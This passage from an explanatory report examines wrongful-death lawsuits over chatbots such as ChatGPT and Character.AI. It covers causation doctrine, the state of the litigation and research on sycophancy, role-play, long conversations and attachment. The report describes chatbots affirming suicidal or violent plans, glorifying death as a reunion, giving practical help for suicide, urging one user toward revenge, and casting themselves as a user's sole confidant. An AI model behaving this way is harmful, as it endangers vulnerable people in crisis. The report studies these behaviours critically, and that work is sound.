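Mathias's lack of a psychiatric history is limited evidence, because he could have hidden suicidal thoughts. Adam's parents learned how long he had been suicidal from his messages to ChatGPT. Mathias might also have read about choosing death, since the Stoics discussed it. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), ChatGPT led him into these conversations "unprompted", but his question about Stoicism started the discussion of philosophy, though perhaps not the turn towards death. The full log could show who first raised the subject of choosing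 death.

The police conclusion also needs caution. IT-Online states without attribution that an investigation found no family or emotional cause. LBCI attributes this finding to the family, who also say that investigators identified long exposure to personalised philosophical discussions as a contributing factor. No published police report appears to confirm this, though the police may well have written it. Even a genuine report would not show what evidence the officers had for blaming the conversations.

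### The adult cases

Zane Shamblin, 23, had recently finished a master's degree at a Texas university when he died by suicide in July 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT affirmed his plans during an hours-long conversation and gave him a helpline number only late in it. Their suit was one of the four wrongful-death suits filed in November 2025. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* also describes suits over violence. In one, lawyers allege that ChatGPT encouraged Stein-Erik Soelberg before he killed his mother and himself in August 2025. In another, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat. Two adults who survived, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversation brought on psychosis. A court has since grouped many of the ChatGPT mental health cases into one California proceeding. Alerting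 a parent would not have been an obvious remedy for most of these adults, so their cases depend more on what the chatbot should have written.

### What has OpenAI changed?

Within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI announced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's and limit some features. The company also said it would send conversations showing acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it considered better at following safety rules, and set up a council of eight experts on wellbeing.

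Edelson PC calls these changes cosmetic. The controls are optional, and a teenager can open an account without a parent's knowledge. According to the complaint, the controls also don't alert parents when a child discusses suicide, but OpenAI said at the launch that it would notify linked parents if it detected signs of acute distress. The criticism that the controls are optional is harder to answer, because Adam's parents didn't know he was confiding in ChatGPT about suicide and so had no particular reason to look for controls.

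In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions. GPT-4o was still available then, and OpenAI did not remove it from the consumer version of ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, ten months after Adam died. OpenAI says that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention, according to *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, a City News Service report on a separate case.

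Mathias asked ChatGPT about ending his life more than six weeks after GPT-4o's removal. If his family's account of the reply is accurate, the danger was not limited to that model. The published accounts don't say whether his parents had set up the parental controls. If they hadn't, his case would also test whether the controls do anything for a child whose parents haven't set them up.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians had compared answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This is a substantial improvement if it carries over to ordinary use, but OpenAI chose the conversations and defined what counted as undesirable. The comparison also didn't measure what happened to users. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many parents received an alert, how quickly it reached them,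 or whether any child got help because of one.

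## Has any court decided that a chatbot caused a death?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided that a chatbot caused anyone's death. No jury has reached a verdict on the question, and no judge seems to have granted summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* still described OpenAI's legal responsibility as unsettled. In the Windsor case, Chail killed nobody, and Hilliard's findings concern Chail's own guilt and illness.

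No coroner seems to have found that a chatbot caused a death, either. Luca Walker, 16, died by suicide in May 2025, hours after asking ChatGPT about it. At the inquest in Winchester, England, the coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, said that AI systems open to young people could be dangerous but that he had no power to intervene directly, according to Origo's *Újabb tinédzsert bátorított öngyilkosságra az AI* (2026), which relays a Daily Mail report. The article mentions no finding that ChatGPT caused the death. The inquest also heard about bullying at Luca's former school and the death of a friend.

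English inquests can't determine liability, but they can establish what contributed to a death. In 2022 another English coroner concluded that online material about self-harm had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. A coroner could presumably reach the same conclusion about a chatbot if the evidence supported it.

### What a family must prove

A family suing over a suicide has to show that each part of its claim is more likely true than not. For negligence, it must prove that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the death. For product liability, it must prove that the product was defective instead of proving that the company was careless. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. A defect is often easier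 to prove than carelessness, so AI companies have good reason to deny that a chatbot is a product.

Whether there was a duty may depend on what the chatbot allegedly did. People generally have to avoid creating dangers for others but rarely have to rescue a stranger. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), parents argued that a church's counsellors should have referred their suicidal son to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no such duty.

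A company could use Nally to defend a chatbot that merely failed to intervene. The ruling would help much less if the chatbot had encouraged the user or argued against his reasons for living. Nally would therefore have been a bigger obstacle for Juliana Peralta's parents, whose main complaint is that Hero comforted her without alerting anyone, than for Sewell Setzer's mother. But a Colorado court would not have had to follow a California ruling, and the defendant in Nally was a church, not a company selling a product designed to keep people talking.

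Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which the defendant's conduct caused a death if the death would not have happened without it. The test gives an odd result when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, because neither fire counts as a cause. Many American courts therefore ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. California's standard jury instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial.

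A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause. The claim by Adam Raine's parents would not fail merely because his illness and isolation also contributed to his death. But California's jury instructions usually add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. OpenAI is trying to meet this condition when it argues that Adam had already found information about suicide elsewhere.

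The law generally treats hastening a death as causing it, although a court may award lower damages if the person would have died soon anyway. This report's definition of a final push is stricter because it requires that the death would otherwise have happened enough later for help to arrive or the crisis to pass.

### Does a suicide break the chain of causation?

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, an independent act that ends the liability of anyone who contributed earlier. In Scheffer v. Railroad Company (1881), a man killed himself eight months after a train collision that his executors said had left him mentally disordered. The US Supreme Court held that the railway was not liable, because his own act was the immediate cause of his death and the company could not have expected it.

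Courts have since made several exceptions. A hospital or jail may be liable if it fails to protect a patient or prisoner it knows is suicidal. A defendant may also be liable if his wrongdoing caused a mental illness so severe that the victim could not control the impulse to die. In Tate v. Canonica (1960), a California appeal court held that someone who sets out to cause serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide even if the victim knew what he was doing. Other courts ask only whether the suicide was foreseeable.

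These exceptions suit different chatbot cases. Amaurie Lacey's family alleges that ChatGPT made him depressed, which fits the exception for illness caused by the defendant if the illness was severe enough. Adam's family has a stronger argument from foreseeability, because he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts for months. But that history also helps OpenAI argue that he might have died anyway. Mathias Habib's family describes no earlier crisis, which helps them show causation but means OpenAI had less warning until he asked ChatGPT about ending his life.

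### What did the Garcia ruling decide?

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims in Megan Garcia's suit continue, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death. She took the complaint as true and asked whether the law would provide a remedy. She dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

At this stage, a complaint could survive despite many mistakes if its allegations were detailed enough. Garcia would still have had to produce evidence, probably survive a request for summary judgment, and persuade a jury. Headlines that treated the ruling as a finding against the chatbot were therefore wrong. But the ruling was an important defeat for the companies, which had hoped to end the case without a trial.

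The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write and users' right to read it. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She left them free to raise the argument again with more evidence.

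In McCollum v. CBS (1988), a California appeal court rejected a claim by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. The court relied partly on the First Amendment, and noted that the singer had not been interacting with any particular listener. A chatbot, by contrast, replies to one person about his own life, sometimes minutes before he dies. Even if a court decides that a chatbot's replies are speech, this difference could help a family distinguish its case from McCollum.

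Conway also separated the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed, and allowed the product claims only so far as they concerned design. This could have made causation easier to prove, because an age check that kept out 14-year-olds would have prevented Sewell from talking to Dany at all, and the meaning of "home" in the chatbot's messages would not have mattered. Character.AI might have replied that Sewell was determined enough to get round the check or find another companion app.

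No jury heard any of this. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and four other families in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available when the agreements became public in January 2026. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate for AI* reports that Character.AI and Google settled the Setzer and Peralta suits without admitting liability. The agreements are very weak evidence about causation, because defendants also settle weak cases to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the risk of a large award.

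Character.AI's bankruptcy has also made a later verdict against it less likely. The company is in Chapter 11, which lets it keep operating while it looks for a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Chapter 11 automatically pauses most lawsuits against Character.AI, but not those against Google, a co-defendant in the settled cases.

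### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The best prospect of a ruling on causation is now a group of cases in California's state courts, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. Coordination puts similar suits from different counties before one judge. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) shows that Judge Stephen Murphy approved coordination on 3 February for twelve suits, including those of the Raine, Lacey and Shamblin families.

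OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, whom he killed. The order doesn't give their reasons, but the Raines had sued months before the other families and may not have wanted to wait for them. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over, and neither side could challenge the other's pleadings during the pause.

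The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that the suits involve the same defendants and the same version of ChatGPT. That is a good reason to examine OpenAI's testing and design choices together, but a much weaker reason to examine causation together, because each family must prove causation from one person's history and messages. Even if a jury found GPT-4o defective, it might conclude that the defect caused one death but not another.

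By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had taken over the proceeding. He approved four co-lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate. The article lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI.

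The court does not appear to have published a trial date. Tech Justice Law expects the four suits it filed in October, including the Habib family's, to join the group. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) gives the total as 33, but this figure comes from a small local site and is less reliable than the court's own list.

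In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that addictive features of Instagram and YouTube had harmed her mental health as a child. The verdict will encourage plaintiffs in the chatbot cases because it suggests that jurors will accept product design as a cause of psychological harm. But the case did not involve a death, so the jurors did not have to decide whether a suicide breaks the legal chain of causation.

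### Suits over shootings

Federal judges may rule on some of the same defences sooner, in cases where a ChatGPT user killed other people. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed the shooter's first account in June 2025 without telling the police. Plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the account did not meet its threshold for contacting them.

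Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss 41 suits over the attack. The company argues that the conversations are protected speech and that ChatGPT is a changing online service, not a fixed, tangible product. It also denies having a psychotherapist's duty to protect third parties, which one victim's husband had invoked. The California Supreme Court recognised that duty in the 1970s, in a case about a patient who killed a woman in 1969 after telling his therapist he would.

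OpenAI also disputes the facts. It says that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If true, this would be good evidence that ChatGPT didn't help choose the target or encourage the attack in February. It is a much weaker answer to the failure-to-warn claim, because the plaintiffs say OpenAI had already seen enough by June to warn someone. Outsiders can't check the figures because OpenAI wants the full record to stay sealed.

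Corley set a hearing for 17 December on OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia and a request by the publisher of the Wall Street Journal to open the records. Rulings on these requests would not decide what caused the shooting.

OpenAI has made similar arguments about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It said that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also said that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI moved in late November to dismiss those too. The argument about factual information would not cover a reply that praised a user's plan, as Sarai praised Chail's.

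### What do the states claim?

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful, such as by promoting suicide and violence or failing to discourage them. The states also accuse OpenAI of making some models sycophantic and human-like to keep people using them, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

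These suits could succeed without anyone proving why a particular person died. Consumer protection cases usually depend on whether a company's claims were likely to mislead people. The states also allege a public nuisance, meaning a danger to residents in general. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge as 8 states allege ChatGPT harms* (2026), they want civil penalties, damages, profits made from young users who were harmed, and court orders changing how ChatGPT treats young users. A victory might therefore change the product more than a single family's verdict would, without settling whether a chatbot caused a death.

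OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards. These protections could help OpenAI resist an order to change the product now, but they are weak evidence of what it told parents in 2024 and 2025.

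### Commonwealth v. Carter

A Massachusetts court held a person responsible for a suicide that she urged by text and phone. Conrad Roy, 18, died in July 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, then 17, had spent days pressing him by text to carry out his plan. In 2017 Judge Lawrence Moniz, sitting without a jury, convicted her of involuntary manslaughter. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in Commonwealth v. Carter (2019).

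Moniz based the conviction on a phone call as well as the texts. Roy had a history of suicide attempts and had made his own preparations, but during the final attempt he became frightened and stopped. Moniz found that Roy broke the chain of his own actions when he stopped, and that Carter restarted it when she told him by phone to go on. She knew he was in danger, stayed on the line and called nobody. The appeal judges agreed that her pressure had overcome his will to live. They also held that the First Amendment did not protect her, because she had used words to commit a crime.

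| What the court relied on in Carter | Sewell Setzer III | Adam Raine |
|---|---|---|
| She knew an attempt was under way | Unclear, because he wrote of coming "home" | The complaint alleges that ChatGPT acknowledged his purpose |
| He had stopped out of fear | Not shown in the published lines | Not shown on the last night, though four days earlier he had talked of waiting for school |
| She told him to continue | The persona approved of his coming home | ChatGPT allegedly gave practical help, but also asked him to talk first |
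| He resumed because of it | He died within seconds or minutes | He died the same day, but the exact interval is not public |
| She called nobody | The complaint describes no alert to anyone | The complaint describes no alert to anyone |

The chatbot cases have better evidence of what was said than Carter did, because the companies have stored the exact wording and order of events. Nobody recorded Carter's decisive call, and the court relied heavily on a message she sent to a friend two months later, describing what she had told Roy. But the public excerpts from the chatbot cases don't show the sequence that made causation so clear in Carter, in which a frightened person stops, receives an instruction and obeys it. The message Sewell sent minutes before he died, which is still blacked out in the public filing, might come closer to showing that sequence, as might the rest of Adam's last conversation.

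The case against Carter also depended on her state of mind, because manslaughter required recklessness and she knew that Roy might die. Software can't stand trial, so a prosecutor would need to show that a company or its staff had that knowledge, perhaps from automatic warnings that someone saw and ignored. According to IT-Online, some of the October suits allege manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide. These civil suits can't send anyone to prison, but it would still be hard to prove that encouragement was deliberate when no human at OpenAI wrote or read the reply.

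## How could a conversation move someone from thought to act?

Researchers can send a chatbot thousands of distressing messages and count the dangerous replies, and they can measure how talking to an agreeable chatbot affects volunteers. But they can't ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that encourages suicide, so nobody can test the whole path from conversation to act. The evidence for each proposed mechanism combines tests of chatbots, experiments on people who are mostly well, and the cases themselves.

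### Sycophancy

When Chail said his purpose was to kill the Queen, his companion called this wise. The usual explanation for such replies is how companies train their models. People rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If people give high ratings to answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, whether or not the user is right.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 models sided with users. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask if they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but in 51% of cases the models replied that the poster was not. The study also gave the models statements about harmful acts, including self-harm. Of the replies that took a clear position,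 47% endorsed the act.

In a further experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds, the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

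Cheng and colleagues argue that these preferences give companies a reason to leave sycophancy in place, but did not test this. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI denied trying to hold users' attention but wrote that it looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. If sycophancy brings people back, OpenAI could unintentionally reward it by using that measure.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, mostly from chats with GPT-4o. Of the 391,562 messages, 69 were from users expressing suicidal thoughts and 82 were about violence. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. They discouraged violence in only 16.7% of the violent cases. The paper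 gives the rate of encouraging violence as 33.3% in a figure but 17% in the text, possibly because the text repeats the rate of discouragement by mistake. Both are higher than the 9.9% for self-harm. Sarai similarly objected to Chail's death but never to the killing he planned.

OpenAI has since removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT, and some newer models are less sycophantic. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of these harmful conversations, stopped at each user message and had models write the next reply. They found sycophancy in 35.5% of the new replies from GPT-4o, about 21% of those from GPT-5.4 and 37.6% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

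It is less clear that sycophancy changes what people decide. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants made choices in 30 areas, some after chatting with an AI. The standard chatbot slanted its advice towards each person's first inclination, yet on average it brought people with opposite inclinations closer together. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks were no more certain of their views than people who used a neutral one. In a separate test with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, which is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' results. An isolated person in crisis might be easier to sway, but these experiments covered only ordinary choices and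 quarrels.

### Role-play

When Sewell Setzer asked if he could come home right now, the persona Dany replied in character, as a queen might to an absent lover. The model receives the persona's description, the story so far and the user's real troubles as one continuous text. Nothing in that text marks where the user stops role-playing, so a sincere disclosure can look like the next line of the scene.

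In their replay test, Moore and colleagues read the reasoning that a large Qwen model wrote out before answering, and found that it frequently justified its replies as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. In one case, it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. This shows that a model can treat a real person's beliefs as part of a story, although the example is about sentience, not suicide, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its answer.

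Indirect language makes this mistake easier. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. It also cites 15-turn simulations in which GPT-4o picked up hints of suicide risk in 8.3% of replies and GPT-5 in 41.7%. Newer software might be better at questioning a phrase like "come home", though GPT-5 still missed most of the hints.

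In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested Replika and Character.AI, two of the companion products closest to these cases. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each between May and July 2026. A language model played six people in crisis, including two teenagers and an elderly widow, who either were thinking about suicide or had a plan. Another model counted harmful behaviours in the replies. Replika produced five or more harmful behaviours in 76.7% of conversations, and three Character.AI personas did so in 85.0% to 92.5%. The rates were 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

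Role-play can't be the whole explanation, because xAI's general assistant, Grok 4.3, reached 82.5% without a persona. The three Character.AI personas all ran on the same underlying model, and the therapist did slightly worse than the bully. Playing any character may make that model less cautious, or the model might respond the same way without one. Liao and colleagues did not test it without a persona, so their results can't show which is true.

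The Character.AI personas were also less likely to recognise danger when it was more obvious. They fully recognised it in 61.7% to 88.3% of conversations when the simulated user was thinking about suicide, but in 16.7% to 28.3% when the user had a plan. Recognition also fell for Grok and Claude, which were not playing characters, so role-play alone may not explain the drop. The personas may have treated the plan as part of a story, but the judging model may also have been stricter about explicit plans.

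Safety filters also have to separate fiction from sincere statements. In the study of real chats, Moore and colleagues revised their labelling software many times to do this, but they still rejected its label on 51 of the 133 messages it had marked as violent thoughts. A company that called parents or the police based on such labels alone would often be wrong.

A chatbot that stays in character can also protect someone. Sarai and Dany, speaking as lovers, both pleaded with their users to stay alive. A plea from the character they loved might have meant more to Chail or Sewell than a flat, official refusal.

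### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in August on the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but later give an answer that breaks its rules "after many messages over a long period of time".

A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a long run of warm, compliant answers probably makes another more likely. Warning signs can also be spread across so many messages that no single one looks serious.

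Peart and colleagues isolated the effect of spreading out the signs. They wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as cooking and replying to a friend, then added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version, all five came in the last message. In the other, they came one at a time, every fifth turn, and everything else the user wrote stayed the same. Two community support workers decided how strongly a good reply should respond, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations in June and July 2026. The table gives the share of replies that met the support workers' standard:

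| Model | All five signs in one message | Same signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Peart and colleagues also compared the strength of the replies using Cliff's delta, $\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$, where $X$ is the strength of a random reply to the gathered signs and $Y$ is the strength of a random reply to the scattered ones. A delta of 0 means no overall difference, and 1 means the reply to the gathered signs is always stronger. All six models tended to reply more strongly to the gathered signs, with deltas from 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 0.75 for Grok 4.3.

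GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the conversations with scattered signs, so the 3% figure makes it sound more negligent than it was. Still, the support workers usually wanted a firmer response. None of the signs was an explicit statement of crisis, such as a plan to die, so the test is more relevant to a slow decline than to the case of Adam Raine, who told ChatGPT plainly that he was suicidal.

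The replay test is closer to Adam's situation because it includes real users who said they were suicidal. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the history, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of such cases, up from 30.0%. The added length had no clear effect on how often the models helped with harm.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claimed a 65% to 80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the company also claimed that the updated model was over 95% reliable even in longer, more difficult conversations. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT short summaries of safety-relevant context and reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant.

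The company ran these tests on its own product, so they need outside confirmation. But Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 through a developers' interface, without ChatGPT's instructions or memory, so the ordinary app may do better than 3%. Liao and colleagues tested the public version in 20-turn conversations and found it recognised nearly every explicit crisis. OpenAI still describes recognising risk that emerges slowly as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

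Some chatbots stop recommending outside help to a suicidal user after a single refusal. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help up to ten times, then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot recommended help, nearly always in its first reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through almost all ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

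A model that is quicker to drop its advice to seek help is not always worse. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its advice but almost never asked about safety once the subject had changed. The Claude models also did best in Peart and colleagues' test, so a model can be good at noticing distress and still drop its advice quickly.

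Many real users refuse help too. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see crisis-line details while searching online about suicide call, and that those with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. ChatGPT repeatedly showed Adam Raine these details, but they apparently did not lead him to outside help. Asking what was stopping him from seeking it might have worked better. In Nepal and colleagues' test, only 2.0% of the replies that kept urging help asked such a question.

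### Attachment and secrecy

Adam wanted to leave a sign of his plans for somebody to find, but ChatGPT asked him to instead make their chat the place where someone saw him. If a user confides only in a chatbot, the people who might stop him don't know they need to.

Nepal and colleagues found that the sooner a chatbot stopped recommending outside help, the more likely it was to present itself as the user's support (rank correlation −0.80 across the 17 products). In one conversation, the scripted user turned down a crisis line and asked to keep talking, and Claude Opus 5 answered, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Claude didn't ask for secrecy, and a friend might say the same thing, but a friend could also visit or phone a parent.

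Liao and colleagues found that companion apps did much less than general assistants to direct users to other people, with crisis-referral coverage of 5.4% against 82.9%. Replies that replaced professional care rose from about two per conversation when the simulated user was thinking about suicide to nearly six when the user had a plan, which is when outside help matters most.

The best evidence from real users is a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot. By the end, those who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But they spent no less time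 with other people, so the chatbot had not isolated them. The chatbot kept no memory between sessions, so a companion app that remembers its user could have a stronger effect.

A shorter experiment by the same team came closer to testing secrecy. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants felt more strongly that they had talked enough about their problem, and expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it. Both effects were small, but feeling that he has talked enough could keep someone with suicidal thoughts from telling his mother.

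In the real chats that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations lasted more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who want long conversations may be more likely to make them romantic.

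People tell chatbots some things they might otherwise have told nobody. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants were less afraid of opening up to an on-screen interviewer if they believed it was fully automated. If Chail would never have told his family about the plan, telling Replika did not replace telling them.

### Death given a meaning

Chail expected to be united with Sarai after death. Pierre offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save humanity, and Sewell promised to come home to Dany. In each case, death could seem to achieve something. A language model's training text includes many stories about lovers who reunite after death, so the model can easily write a reunion when a romantic role-play turns to death. This explanation follows from how role-play works, but the experiments described here don't test it directly.

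Liao and colleagues counted replies that glorified suicide or treated it as normal. In companion apps, these replies became more common once the simulated user had a plan, as did replies that encouraged action or gave practical help. Of 240 such conversations, 170 contained at least one of these behaviours. The apps glorified suicide more to the bereaved elderly character than to the others. A widow has someone to be reunited with, so this may be the closest these tests come to the promises Sarai and Eliza made. But the category is too broad to show how often a persona offered a reunion.

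A chatbot can also give violence a meaning. One man in the real chats believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first. If he still wanted revenge after that, it told him to take it with her beside him, as "retribution incarnate". Chail also saw himself as an avenger, and his companion expressed admiration for the role.

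We can only infer from the cases whether such a meaning makes a real person more likely to act, and the cases are ambiguous because the users supplied much of that meaning themselves. Meaning can also save someone. Chail gave up his attack after remembering Sarai's message that his purpose was to live.

### Practical help

The Raines allege that ChatGPT answered their son's practical questions on the night he died. A dangerous question can look like an ordinary factual one unless the software connects it to what the user wrote earlier.

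The 2025 Stanford study *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* tested how models of GPT-4o's generation respond to common mental health symptoms. In one scenario, a user who had just lost a job asked a factual question whose answer could help with a suicide. Peart and colleagues report that the models, on average, responded inappropriately to at least 20% of the scenarios, compared with 7% for sixteen human therapists.

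In another 2025 test, Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk. They put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times (HealthDay, 2025). Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reported that the chatbots generally avoided direct answers to the very-high-risk questions but were inconsistent at intermediate levels. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions, apparently those one level below the top, 78% of the time. Someone planning a suicide might well ask questions from either level.

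Companies have replaced the models in both studies, and some of the newer ones do much better. In the replay test, GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions facilitated harm in at most 0.4% of replies, but a version of Grok 4.20 did so in 11.6%, almost the same rate as in the original chats. In companion apps, Liao and colleagues found that practical help usually came with glorification.

None of these tests can show that the information changed what somebody did, which OpenAI and the Raines also dispute in Adam's case.

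### From simulated patients to real ones

Most of these tests replace the person in crisis with a script or a language model. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) pairs 30 simulated profiles with nine chatbots and warns that its users are approximations, not calibrated to real patients. In Nepal and colleagues' test, the user refused help in the same words every time, whereas a real person might waver. The replay test used messages from real people, but they could not react to the new replies, so a better reply could not change what they wrote next.

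*SAFE-Teen* (2026) deals with part of this problem by varying how openly simulated teenagers talk and how they respond to refusals and advice. Good replies are still hard to define. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first while others cared more about engagement or cultural context.

| Mechanism | In models | In users | In the cases |
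|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Shown, but varies widely between models | Shown for everyday quarrels, with mixed results on decisions | Clear in Chail's messages, effect inferred |
| Role-play | Harm shown in companion apps, but not that role-play causes it | Not tested here | Inferred, mainly from Setzer |
| Long conversations | Shown, though less for some current models | Not tested here | Alleged in Raine |
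| Attachment and secrecy | Shown for attachment, hardly tested for secrecy | Small effects on attitudes, none on time with others | Alleged in Raine |
| Death given a meaning | Shown only as part of a broader category | Not tested here | Inferred from Chail, Pierre and Setzer |
| Practical help | Shown, but very rare in some newer models | Not tested here | Alleged in Raine |

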